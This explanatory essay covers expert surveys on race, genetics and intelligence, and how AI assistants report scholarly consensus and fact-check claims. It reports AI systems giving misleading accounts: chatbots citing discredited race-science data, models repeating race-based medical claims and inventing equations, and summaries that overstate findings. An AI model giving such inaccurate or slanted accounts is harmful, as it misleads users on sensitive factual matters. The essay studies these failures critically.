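A vague statement can also produce a split that disappears once the wording is more specific. Respondents were divided on "Race influences health", with 41% agreeing and 42% disagreeing. Someone could agree with that statement because they blame discrimination for ill health or because they blame genes. But 71% disagreed that genetic differences between races explain health disparities, and 95% disagreed that genetic differences between racial groups explain *most* behavioural differences between individuals of different races. The survey did not include a statement about whether genes contribute to those behavioural differences at all, so it would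 be a mistake to report that 95% reject any genetic contribution.

About a third of the anthropologists took neither side on genetic clusters. The genetic evidence is clearer than their survey answers, since researchers have repeatedly recovered rough continental clusters from genetic data. Two-thirds of the anthropologists also disagreed that self-identified race in the United States "highly corresponds" to genetic inferences of ancestry, although Tang's team had found that it nearly always matched a person's genetic cluster. Some respondents may have been thinking of people with mixed ancestry, for whom the correspondence is looser, and others may not have known the genetics. Either way, an assistant should report these answers as the opinions of anthropologists and use the genetic studies to judge whether the clusters exist.

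### Who the anthropologists were

Of the 1,918 professionals, about 54% were cultural anthropologists and 201 (10%) were biological anthropologists. Four in five lived in the United States. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that the biological anthropologists in their sample may be unusual. In 2010 the association's board removed the word "science" from its long-range plan, and some of the more scientifically minded members may have avoided the association afterwards.

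Of the biological anthropologists who answered, 47% agreed that no races exist now or ever did, compared with 53% of their colleagues. The gap was wider on the claim that race has no biological influence on health, which 37% of biological anthropologists and 50% of their colleagues accepted. Including more biological anthropologists would therefore change the overall figures only a little, unless those who didn't respond think quite differently.

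The same breakdown helps with a comparison over time. In a study published in 1978, 17% of respondents, all of them physical anthropologists, agreed that no races exist now or ever did. By 2013, 47% of physical anthropologists agreed, which is a large increase. Agreement appears to have tripled if the 1978 figure is compared with the 2013 figure for all respondents, but most of the 2013 respondents were not physical anthropologists.

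Other studies have examined what anthropologists mean by their answers. *A Qualitative Analysis of How Anthropologists Interpret the Race Construct* (Ifekwunigwe, Wagner and colleagues, 2017) drew on the same survey project and found that anthropologists describe the construction of race in several different ways, so even "race is a social construct" covers a range of views. *Perceptions of Race and Ancestry in Teaching, Research, and Public Engagement* (Adams and Pilloud, 2021), a later survey of biological anthropologists, found that a large majority regarded race as social and as separate from ancestry. Most also thought that ancestry categories should follow geography, with labels such as African, Asian and European. A yes-or-no question about race would miss that many biological anthropologists reject biological races but are comfortable with continental ancestry.

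### Geneticists, and anthropologists in other countries

The genetic senses of the claim call for a similar table of geneticists' views. The closest counterpart is *A content analysis of the views of genetics professionals* (Nelson, Yu and colleagues, 2018), by several of the same researchers. They analysed written comments from 515 genetics professionals and concluded that what race is and what it means remain "both professionally and personally contentious" for many of them. The comments dealt with the several meanings of race, its use as a stand-in for genetic ancestry, and its relevance to health. Because the study analysed themes, it does not provide a percentage to compare with the anthropologists' 86%. People who write comments may also find the subject more contentious than those who only tick boxes. An assistant can cite the study as evidence that geneticists disagree about the word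 "race", but not as evidence that they are split over whether humans have subspecies.

Views also differ between countries. Katarzyna Kaszycka, Goran Štrkalj and Jan Strzałko (2009) reported on a survey of European anthropologists in 2002 and 2003. Those trained in Western Europe rejected the concept of biological race more often than those trained in Eastern Europe, and physical anthropologists rejected it more often than people in other disciplines. Leonard Lieberman and colleagues (2004) compared several regions and found rejection most common in the United States and Canada and least common in Russia and China.

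Some of this is a difference in vocabulary, since Polish anthropologists who keep the word "race" often mean little more by it than "population". But national differences of this size also suggest that training and politics influence the answers, both in countries where anthropologists reject race and in those where they keep it. "Anthropologists reject biological race" is a safe summary for the United States in 2013 but a less reliable one for the whole world.

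### Intelligence researchers on group differences

The most contentious survey question is whether inherited differences contribute to gaps in test scores between racial groups. For *Survey of Expert Opinion on Intelligence and Aptitude Testing*, Snyderman and Rothman (1987) mailed a questionnaire to 1,020 social scientists and educators in 1984, and 661 completed it. Asked what causes the gap in average IQ between black and white Americans, 45% chose "both genetic and environmental", 15% chose environment alone and 1% chose genes alone. Another 24% thought the data were insufficient, and 14% gave no answer.

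The 65% response rate is far higher than in any later survey of this kind. Snyderman and Rothman also telephoned 40 of the people who had not replied. Most said they were too busy or not qualified. On questions that enough of them answered, their views did not differ significantly from those of the original respondents.

The survey's main weakness is the option "both", which covers someone who attributes 2% of the gap to genes as well as someone who attributes 90%. It is a majority answer only if one leaves out the people who gave no answer. Most of the sample came from education and the psychology of testing, and only 60 of the 1,020 came from the Behavior Genetics Association. The survey also predates nearly all modern genetic data.

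*2013 survey of expert opinion on intelligence* (Rindermann, Coyle and Becker, 2013) gives preliminary results from a later survey, which asked what percentage of the black–white gap is due to genes. The researchers invited 1,237 people, mainly authors in psychology journals and members of a society for intelligence research. Of these, 228 (18%) took part, and only 70 finished the questionnaire. The average answer was 47%, but respondents were deeply split, with 42% putting the genetic share at 40% or lower, including 17% who put it at zero, and 39% putting it at 60% or higher.

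Rindermann, Becker and Coyle (2016) invited 1,345 people to take part in their *Survey of Expert Opinion on Intelligence*, and 265 responded. The results on differences between countries are based on the answers of 71 people, about 5% of those invited. Genes received an average weight of 17%, and two education factors together received 22%. The researchers processed the ratings heavily to get these weights. The original ratings added up to 440% on average, so the researchers scaled them down to 100%, and they counted blanks as zero.

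Rindermann and colleagues admit that self-selection could have biased the results. They also argue that the low response matters less than it seems, because perhaps only 20 to 50 scientists study international differences in intelligence, so their 71 respondents may outnumber the entire field. If that estimate is right, at least 21 of the respondents, and possibly most of them, were not specialists in what they were rating.

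For *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024) surveyed a broader group. In late 2021 they invited 4,603 professors at leading American universities and received 470 responses, about 10%. One statement was that genetic differences explain at least 10% of the variance in race differences in intelligence test scores. This wording improves on "both" because it states a threshold. The professors rated their confidence in the statement from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true), and some chose 0 while others chose 100.

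Clark and colleagues also found that the more confident professors were in conclusions their peers consider taboo, the more likely they were to keep quiet about them. Public statements may therefore make the field look more united than it is. An anonymous survey reduces this problem, though people who are afraid to speak may also be reluctant to respond.

These surveys show wide disagreement among the psychologists who chose to answer, and none establishes a consensus for or against a genetic contribution. They add no genetic evidence, so an assistant has no reason to change the verdict that nobody has shown that inherited differences cause the gap.

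### Which experts are competent on which sense

In Wagner's survey, 95 per cent of anthropologists denied that genes explain most behavioural differences, while intelligence researchers in Rindermann's survey attributed, on average, nearly half of one such difference to genes. The surveys asked different questions, but much of the contrast must come from the choice of experts. An assistant that reports what "experts believe" without saying which experts is therefore, in effect, taking a side.

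One reasonable approach is to ask what evidence would change the verdict and who works with that evidence. For claims about subspecies and genetic clusters, those people are population geneticists and biological anthropologists. Cultural anthropologists, historians and sociologists know more about how societies draw racial lines and how those lines affect people. Their large share of Wagner's sample is an advantage on that question but a drawback on whether genetic data can sort people by continent.

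Specialists in testing know how large the gap in test scores is and whether the tests are biased, but explaining the gap also takes knowledge of genetics and of the environments in which people grow up. In *Controversy Requires Competence*, Turkheimer and Harden (2024) focused on competence when they criticised a later paper by Rindermann and two other colleagues on the test scores of refugees in Germany. Greenspan (2022), in *Genes, Heritability, ‘Race’, and Intelligence*, accepts that genes influence cognitive ability but calls some inferences about racial differences "highly dubious". Greenspan works in a pathology department, though, so a strict rule about credentials could exclude some of the critics as well.

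Surveying only specialists can bias the result, because people tend to specialise in questions they already think worthwhile. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, about 15% accepted or leaned towards belief in God, compared with roughly 70% of those who specialised in the philosophy of religion. The specialists know the arguments best, but many of them probably believed before they chose the field. Something similar could be true of people who study group differences in intelligence, and of people who study racism. When specialists and the wider field disagree, the honest course is to report both views. The choice of group matters less when they agree, as in Snyderman and Rothman's survey, where respondents with more specific expertise gave much the same answers as the rest.

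The views of a survey's organisers are also worth checking. Wagner and colleagues end by urging anthropologists to fight racism, and Rindermann and colleagues wanted to counter what they saw as a media habit of citing marginal researchers as the experts. These aims are reasons to read the questions and the invitation list before quoting a percentage, though they don't make the counts wrong.

### Panels that record confidence

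Economists have standing panels that avoid some of these problems. The Clark Center, a research centre at the University of Chicago, regularly polls more than 80 economists through an American and a European panel (*US Economic Experts Panel*). Because each panel polls the same people every time, readers can see who the experts are and how many did not answer. Panellists also rate their confidence in their answer from 1 to 10.

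The Clark Center's *Methodology* describes two ways of counting votes. The unweighted result is a percentage of the whole panel, including members who did not answer. The weighted result leaves those members out and weights each vote by the member's confidence. Suppose that on a panel of ten, six members agree with a statement, each with a confidence of 4, three disagree, each with a confidence of 8, and one doesn't answer. The unweighted result is 60% to 30% in favour. The weighted result is an even split, with 24 points on each side. A reader who sees both results can tell that the majority was less confident than the minority.

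Since September 2022 the centre has also used only two words for the size of an effect. A "measurable" effect has a clear direction, though experts might differ on whether it is substantial. A "substantial" effect is large enough to matter for the behaviour in question. The 2013 question about the minimum wage was whether jobs would be "noticeably" harder to find, so each economist had to decide what counted as noticeable.

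In one poll, the Clark Center asked whether insufficient energy production and related problems were a substantial threat to the American economy, as a presidential declaration of emergency had asserted. The median answer was "disagree", and the median confidence was 7. An assistant could report both results in one sentence.

Confidence ratings are an imperfect guide to accuracy. A pstblog analysis (2016) of 7,024 votes found that economists were more confident when they chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". Confidence also rose with distance from the panel's median view, though most of that pattern came from only 25 votes. Weighting by confidence therefore gives extra influence to people with strong opinions. The organisers also choose the panellists, largely from leading universities, so the panel may miss views that are more common elsewhere in the profession.

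Even so, a confidence rating in Wagner's survey might have shown whether the third of anthropologists who took neither side on genetic clusters did not know the research or firmly believed the question was badly put.

### A summary of expert opinion on race

Any short summary should name the sense of the claim, the group surveyed and the date, because a change in any of them can change the number. For someone who asks what scholars think about race and biology, an assistant could write:

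In a 2013 survey of 1,918 professional anthropologists, 86% rejected the idea that humans can be subdivided into biological races. They were split on whether genetic data can sort people by continent of origin, with 29% agreeing and 37% disagreeing. Most of the respondents lived in the United States, and only a tenth were biological anthropologists.

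## How assistants report what scholars believe

When someone asks, "Do scholars think race has a biological basis?", an assistant can draw on patterns its model learned in training or on pages it retrieves while answering. Most current assistants use both, and the two sources lead to different kinds of errors.

### Answers from memory

When an assistant answers from memory, it tends to follow whatever its training text repeated most, which on this question is probably some version of "race is a social construct". Repetition is a fair guide in technical subjects, but people also write about race in everyday talk. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, argue that models mostly give mainstream answers about science because mainstream science dominates online writing about it. In everyday talk, they add, disreputable views are nearly as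 common as respectable ones, so developers have to correct for them afterwards.

Memory is much worse at detail. Wagner's survey of anthropologists may appear a few times in a model's training data and the slogan many thousands of times, so the model is more likely to reproduce the slogan than the figure of 86%, the year, or where most respondents lived (the United States). Memory also lags behind when the prevailing view in a field changes, since the old textbooks outnumber the new guideline.

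Early assistants often invented references as well. In 2023 William Walters and Esther Wilder had ChatGPT write short literature reviews and found that 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 did not exist. Retrieval has made invented references less common because the assistant can link to a page it has found. The usual error now is to cite a real page that supports less than the answer claims.

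### Answers from retrieved pages

When an assistant searches, the model turns the question into one or more queries. A search engine returns a ranked list of pages with a snippet from each. The model opens some of the pages, possibly very few, and writes an answer with links. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, found that OpenAI's GPT Luna 5.6 opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

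Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, measured how well different search methods recover what a field accepts. Their test, ProClaim-eval, has 718 claims from molecular biology, nuclear physics and astronomy, such as "CSK directly activates SRC", a claim about two proteins. The correct answers come from the records of experts who maintain five scientific databases. A system can answer that the literature supports the claim, refutes it, or leaves it uncertain. Agreement is the share of all claims on which the system matches the experts, so an abstention counts as a miss.

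The researchers compared several methods using the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 406 of the claims, all about interactions between molecules. The approximate figures below combine results they reported separately for two databases.

| What the model worked from | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|
| Memory alone | about 55% |
| Five abstracts from one search | 52.2% |
| One abstract chosen by an expert | 60.3% |
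| Repeated searches by Claude Code or Codex, two general-purpose agents | about 76 to 77% |
| Repeated searches by ProClaim, the researchers' own system | about 78% |

A single search gave slightly worse results than no search, mainly because the model tended to answer that a claim was false if none of the five abstracts explicitly supported it. An abstract on a related subject is not evidence either way.

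An agent that searches repeatedly can look for what its first results left out. ProClaim also keeps a written list of facts, each with its source and a note of whether it supports the claim, and a separate program judges when the list is long enough to stop. In a sample of 200 claims, the researchers gave the model the same papers in different forms. It agreed with the experts on 77% of claims when it read the extracted facts, 70% when it read the full texts and 65% when it read the abstracts. Repeated searching did not always help. On the nuclear physics claims, Claude Code and Codex abstained more than half the time and matched the experts on only about a fifth.

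The error about missing support probably also occurs in social science, and may be worse there. Few recent genetics papers state that humans have no subspecies, so a model that searches five abstracts for that statement could easily miss it.

The percentages are unlikely to carry over to social science, because each ProClaim claim has one meaning and a curator has already judged it. In one of the databases, a claim could count as accepted with only two supporting publications, which would be a very low bar for a claim about race and intelligence. Building the same test for social science would first require separating the different meanings of each claim and finding experts on each one.

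### One source taken for a whole field

Assistants can find few good pages on some questions. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, Patrik Hermansson, a researcher with the British anti-racism group Hope Not Hate, searched Google for "Pakistan IQ" in 2024. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, gave him a precise figure. For Kenya the figure was 75.2, according to the news site Mind Matters. Hermansson recognised the numbers from the dataset he was trying to debunk. Its author was Richard Lynn, a psychologist who had led the Pioneer Fund, a longtime funder of research on racial differences. Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot also used Lynn's data.

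Critics object that many of Lynn's national averages come from small, unrepresentative samples. But researchers who distrust national averages don't usually publish rival ones, so a search for a number mostly finds people willing to supply one. Google partly concedes this in WIRED's *Google, Microsoft, and Perplexity Are Promoting Scientific Racism in Search Results* (2024), where it says that some queries may not have much high-quality web content. Google removed the AI summaries for these queries, but WIRED still found Lynn's figures in the excerpt that Google displays above its ordinary links.

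Human writers can make similar mistakes while correcting this one. *Silicon Valley Is Reviving the Discredited and Discriminatory Idea of ‘Race Science’*, an opinion article in Scientific American, argues against fixed national IQs by noting that Kenya's "national IQ" rose by 26.3 points between 1984 and 1998. The underlying study, by Tamara Daley and colleagues (2003), tested rural children, not a national sample. A rise of that size is still evidence against fixed scores, but the study does not give an average for Kenya.

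An assistant can also misreport what scholars believe by citing papers that experts reject. *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for 'Race Science'* (McIntire, 2026) describes at least 16 papers by a group that improperly obtained data on American children and used it to argue that races differ in intelligence for biological reasons. Mainstream geneticists reject the work. ChatGPT and Grok have both cited some of the papers, and Grok referred users of X to the research more than two dozen times in January 2026 alone. We don't know how many questions about race and intelligence Grok answered that month, so we can't tell how common the problem is. An assistant that reads only a paper's headline result would also miss how small some of the samples are. One ranking of ethnic groups by IQ, which a member of the group published in 2023, included 33 Korean and Japanese children and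 17 Pacific Islanders.

Collins and colleagues showed that a slanted set of sources can make a model's answers much worse. They gave a customised version of ChatGPT, running on GPT-5.1, ten papers from viXra, a repository for physics outside the mainstream, and told it to treat the papers as authoritative and not to compare them with other work. They then asked about the fine structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism. Two physicists scored the ordinary ChatGPT's answers between 6 and 10 out of 10, and mostly gave the customised version 0 or 1. The customised answers were fluent, and the researchers saw no reason why a layperson would doubt them. Because the instructions ruled out any comparison, the study is better evidence of what a dishonest operator could do than of what happens in an ordinary search.

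Developers often deal with such failures one at a time, as Google did with national IQs. *Just Asking Questions* (2025), an audit of how chatbots respond to conspiracy theories, found signs of particular care around race and ethnicity, but argued that case-by-case exclusions can't keep up with everything people might ask. In August 2026, Tangermann and Christian reported in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups* that AI Overviews was giving overtly racist answers to a different kind of question.

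### Grokipedia as a source

Some of the pages an assistant can retrieve were written by AI. Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia, in October 2025. Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis, in *What did Elon change?* (2025), found that 56% of its articles were basically derived from Wikipedia. Grokipedia cited twice as many sources as Wikipedia, but a smaller share of them were reliable. Part of that comparison used ratings by Wikipedia's own editors, who are hardly neutral about a rival. Their bias can't as easily account for Grokipedia's 42 citations of the Nazi website Stormfront, though these are a tiny fraction of its total citations.

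Researchers disagree about how much Grokipedia uses academic work. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that it relied on academic sources more than Wikipedia did, while *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) found that academic work made up a smaller share of its sources than of Wikipedia's in every subject area. The second study calculated the share for each article and then averaged the results, and the two studies may also have classified sources differently. Researchers agree more about where the two encyclopedias differ. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which compared 1,394 pairs of articles, notes that earlier studies found the largest differences and the weakest sourcing on political and controversial subjects.

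The evidence on race comes from journalists. The Guardian's *White nationalist talking points and racial pseudoscience* found entries that promoted white nationalist arguments and were aimed at reviving ideas associated with scientific racism. This shows that such entries exist, but a selection of entries can't show how typical they are.

The copied articles are a less obvious hazard for an assistant than the racist ones. If it finds the same statement in Wikipedia and Grokipedia, it may mistake the copy for a second source.

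### Findings stated too broadly

Even with good sources, an assistant can report a finding more broadly than the study allows. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, mostly abstracts from leading science and medical journals. They looked for three changes: dropping a quantity so that a result seems to apply to a whole category, changing a result from the past tense to the present, and turning a description into a recommendation. In one example, a study found that a drug at two specific weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A model summarised this by calling the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease.

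DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. The odds of containing a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high for the models' summaries as for summaries that experts had written for doctors. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds. Among the newer models, only the Claude models produced summaries that did not differ significantly from the originals.

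The test was strict enough to count a change from "did not result in" to "does not increase" as a broader claim, though many readers would see little difference. Peters and Chin-Yee also did not check whether the evidence justified the broader wording. But such small changes matter a great deal with surveys, because a result from one survey in 2013 can easily become "anthropologists reject biological races".

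Later work suggests one reason models write this way. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek to rate short conclusions such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events." Laypeople thought these unquantified statements applied more widely and were more credible than most scientists did, and the models rated them higher still. A model may therefore broaden a finding when summarizing it, and a lay reader may broaden it further.

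Reading only abstracts adds to the risk in some fields. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used a language model to rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, abstracts tended to state the result more strongly than discussion sections did. On the race question, this is a bigger concern for genetics papers than for surveys of anthropologists.

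Singha Roy and colleagues tested more recent systems on long reports that combine many sources. Their method extracts a report's main conclusions, then has one AI agent search the cited documents for support and another search them for exceptions and contrary results. A model then scores each conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5, with 3 or more treated as materially misleading. Across four sets of questions, about 23 to 32% of conclusions were misleading by this standard for two OpenAI models, 45 to 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 85 to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. An agent whose only task is to find exceptions will usually find some, so the gaps between systems are probably more informative than the absolute rates. Claude did well in the 2025 test but not in this one, so a maker's reputation for careful summaries is a poor guide to how its newer models handle a harder task.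 Fewer than 2% of each system's conclusions got the worst score, which includes claims with no support at all.

### When nobody has answered the question

On some questions, scholars have not established an answer either way, and assistants often fail to say so. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, took 40 questions from papers newly accepted at a computer science conference and kept those papers out of the models' search results. When asked for a yes-or-no judgement on whether anyone had already studied each question, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered no for 98% of them. In its ordinary answers, it said this plainly only 8% of the time. Most of the other answers described related work as though it had mostly answered the question. When an earlier paper had answered a question, the six systems tested said so plainly in 88 to 100% of cases.

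Closely related papers seem to cause much of the hedging. When Zyskind replaced the closest paper with one that only shared its topic, the share of hedged answers fell from 61% to 33%, though the size of the effect may differ outside computer science. The same problem could affect answers about the claim that inherited differences cause racial gaps in test scores. No study has shown that they do, but an assistant could present the large related literature on heritability within groups and on polygenic scores as a partial answer.

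Zyskind also tried a remedy that builds the answer from the model's separate judgement and a separate check of what each cited paper did. In 95% of cases, Astra's answer then stated plainly that the question was open. Simply asking models to put their judgement first helped much less, because the description of earlier work that followed still made the question sound half answered.

### Race in medicine

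*Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (Omiye, Lester and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of what assistants say about race. Doctors wrote nine questions and put each one five times to ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. Asked about the genetic basis of race, almost all the models replied that race is a social construct and that genetics does not match social categories. The same models' answers about patients were not very consistent with this view.

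Kidney function is the clearest case. Doctors estimate it from a blood test, and older equations adjusted the result for Black patients. In 2021 American kidney specialists recommended an equation without race. Both versions of ChatGPT still sometimes recommended using race, and sometimes justified it with false statements about Black people's muscle mass. The models brought race into answers about lung capacity only when the question mentioned it. All four described racial differences in skin thickness, which the researchers counted as false. Every GPT-4 answer correctly stated that Black and white patients have the same pain threshold, while some of Claude's answers gave a biological reason for a difference. The models also made up some equations.

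Omiye and colleagues suggest that human graders may have corrected the models on well-known questions, such as those about race and genetics, late in training. That would explain why the models got the general statement right but its consequences wrong. However, the developers had not published enough about training for anyone to check.

Within days, a think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, published a rebuttal, *Unpacking the Bias in Claims of AI Bias* (2023), which argues that several of the "debunked" claims are disputed. Omiye and colleagues cite one study from 2000 to support their statement that skin thickness does not differ. The rebuttal cites newer work, including a 2022 review which found that the outer layer of skin was thinner in white people than in African or Asian people at almost every site on the body. This is a good objection, and it also applies to the survey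 of medical trainees described earlier, which counted a belief in thicker Black skin as false. The objection about kidneys is weaker. Dropping race from the old equation may underestimate kidney function in Black patients, so there is reason to debate which equation is best. But an answer in 2023 still needed to say that specialists had moved to a different one, and nobody defends the invented equations.

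Deb and Rodman (2024), in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, gave two models the questionnaire from that survey of trainees. Gemini Pro rated 24% of the false statements as at least possibly true, compared with 9% for GPT-4 and 12% for the trainees. The prompts also included the age, sex and training year of a real trainee, so the models may partly have been imitating a student. The models did not rate Black patients' pain lower overall, but among both models and trainees, lower ratings for Black patients were associated with false beliefs.

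Tests of newer models have measured different things. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, from May 2026, examined 36,000 invented patient cases written by o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. For most of the 18 diseases, the share of patients from at least one racial group differed from American statistics by more than 20%, and both models tended to overrepresent Black patients. A month later, *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* reported that GPT-5's accuracy on written cases did not differ significantly by the patient's race. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a few small differences, about as many as chance would produce in 108 comparisons.

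Neither study asked a model to explain how race affects kidneys or skin. Current assistants very likely do better on the kidney question, if only because the newer equation has had five years to spread through their training text. The skin question would be more interesting to repeat, because a good answer would have to report a disagreement.

### Where experts agree and where they do not

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared models' positions on policies that experts largely agree about with their positions on policies that divide experts. The first group covered carbon emissions, genetically modified organisms, free trade, water fluoridation and vaccination. The second had fifteen proposals on matters such as immigration and the minimum wage. The researchers asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and a smaller model from each company to give a short rationale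 and answer yes or no. Every model sided with the experts on all five subjects. On the contested proposals, the models leaned liberal more often than conservative.

The researchers then had the models vote on behalf of 100 invented Americans. When GPT-4o predicted how each person would vote on the contested proposals, the votes matched its own default position 63% of the time. When it judged what would be best for each person in the long run, they matched 83% of the time. The same change of instructions raised average support across the models for more immigration from 59% to 92%. It also moved votes towards the expert position where there was one, with support for limiting carbon emissions rising from 75% to nearly 100%.

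Five subjects is a small sample, and on climate and vaccination, American liberals tend to hold the same position as experts. Free trade and genetically modified organisms are therefore better evidence that the models followed experts rather than a political leaning. The models also date from 2024, and they voted on policies, which involves values as well as facts.

The models in the study took a position whether or not experts had one, so someone who relies on an assistant's account of a field can't tell from the position alone whether experts have reached a consensus. If they haven't, the assistant has to say so explicitly.

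## How often the verdicts are right

Researchers measure accuracy by giving a model claims that someone has already judged and counting how often its verdicts match the earlier ones. The score depends on the model, the difficulty of the claims and the quality of the earlier verdicts. It also means little without knowing what a checker could score by giving the same answer every time, which several studies don't report.

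Keys are most reliable for plain questions about whether something happened.

### False stories in the news

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes a July 2026 test of six popular chatbots, all with web access. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked each chatbot two questions about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. One question was neutral, and the other assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine, so the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed it. All six chatbots rejected that question's premise.

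On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunk, an answer had to correct the falsehood at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. Meta AI failed on a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France. It attributed the story to a French magazine that had never published it, and added a caveat only in the sixth paragraph. Google objected that many "failed" answers gave useful context and links. That may be true, but someone who reads only the first few lines of such an answer sees only the false version.

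NPR also counted how often each tool left a falsehood completely unchallenged. Chatbots did this less often than ordinary search results, and the AI summaries above those results did it more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's failed to debunk most of theirs.

These are good results for recent assistants. But every story in the test was false, so an assistant that called everything false would have scored 100%. The test doesn't measure how often assistants reject true claims.

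Full Fact runs a harder test, because there may be no other fact-check for the models to find. Since February 2026 it has asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models about claims just before publishing its own articles on them. It recorded 39 major errors in the first five months, most of them about pictures and videos. For instance, most of the models it asked said that an AI-generated picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair flight was real. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so we can't work out an error rate.

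Models' answers often improved after a fact-check was published. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture got it right afterwards. However, two Gemini models continued to classify a fake Artemis II photograph of Earth as real. Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, but then incorrectly said that he was not the mayor of New York.

OpenAI and Google complained that Full Fact had used the interface for software developers instead of the ordinary apps. Google added that some of the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website debunked the same claims when the company retested them. Full Fact's articles were online by then, so the retest doesn't show how the website would have responded when the claims were new.

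### Political claims

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on 6,137 claims that PolitiFact had rated between 2007 and 2024. For each claim, the models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six labels or an option for not having enough information.

The researchers scored the models using macro F1. For each label, precision (P) is the share of the model's uses of that label that were correct, and recall (R) is the share of claims with that label that the model labeled correctly. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are high. Macro F1 is the average F1 over the six labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would score about 0.17 if all the labels were equally common.

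The models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 from memory alone. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search added 0.50 to GPT-4o's score but lowered the scores of Google's models, probably because those models rarely found anything useful to cite.

The researchers then built a database of summaries of PolitiFact's articles and gave each model the three, six or nine summaries closest to the claim. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that the best result, from GPT-4o, was 0.90, compared with 0.27 without the summaries. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are limited by their access to the right information, not by how they reason about it.

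Every summary in the experiment ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the top three for 96% of claims, so a model could do very well by recognising it and copying the label. That is useful when a fact-checker has already dealt with a claim, but it tells us little about whether the model could have reached the same verdict from the evidence. The gain from web search has a similar explanation, at least in part, since GPT-4o with search linked to the matching PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers.

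The six-point scale also accounts for some of the low scores. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-3 matched nearly 70% of PolitiFact's verdicts when the researchers reduced the scale to true and false. On the full scale, its accuracy ranged from 10% for "True" claims to 47% for "Mostly True" ones. Lim found that human fact-checkers also agree less in the middle of the scale. Newer models have since replaced all 15 in the 2025 study, which included o1, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-R1.

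Accuracy figures can also mislead when a model may decline to answer. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) tested five models, now also old, using a collection of 61,514 claims in 30 languages. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 73%, but declined to classify 43% of the claims. These figures add up to more than 100%, so the accuracy must refer only to the claims it classified, and GPT-4o classified roughly 42% of all the claims correctly. The much smaller LLaMA 3.1 8B was 63% accurate and declined only 10%, so it classified about 56% of all the claims correctly.

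The five models tested also misjudged claims worded as facts more often than claims worded as opinions. One of them, GPT-3.5, had sorted the claims into these two groups, and a manual check of 50 claims found two sorting mistakes. If this finding holds for newer models, a claim stated confidently as fact is not necessarily easier for an assistant to check.

In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (November 2026), Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues found that declining to give a verdict had a similar effect. They gave models 300 claims with evidence that human fact-checkers had collected, mixed with irrelevant passages. A model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) was right on 186 claims, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family was right on only 156. The larger model declined to give a verdict far more often and was no more accurate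 when it did give one. Asking the smaller model five times and taking the majority verdict raised its total to 196.

Even when given the evidence, the smaller model got more than a third of the claims wrong. The researchers had deliberately added claims with conflicting or insufficient evidence, which are the hardest kind, and both models are small enough to run on a single machine. A leading assistant might well do better, but contested social-science claims often have conflicting evidence too.

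### When fact-checkers disagree

All of these tests treat the fact-checkers' verdict as correct. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) also measured how often fact-checkers agree with one another. They collected 1,671,841 English-language requests in which X users asked Grok or Perplexity to check something between February and September 2025. This total is higher than Indicator's estimate, which covers a period starting a month later. The requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots and were mostly about politics, economics and current events. Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to ask Grok, while Democrats were more likely to ask Perplexity.

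The two bots agreed on 52.6% of the posts they both rated. On 13.6%, one bot rated the claim true and the other rated it false. In these cases, at least one must have been wrong, unless they interpreted the post differently.

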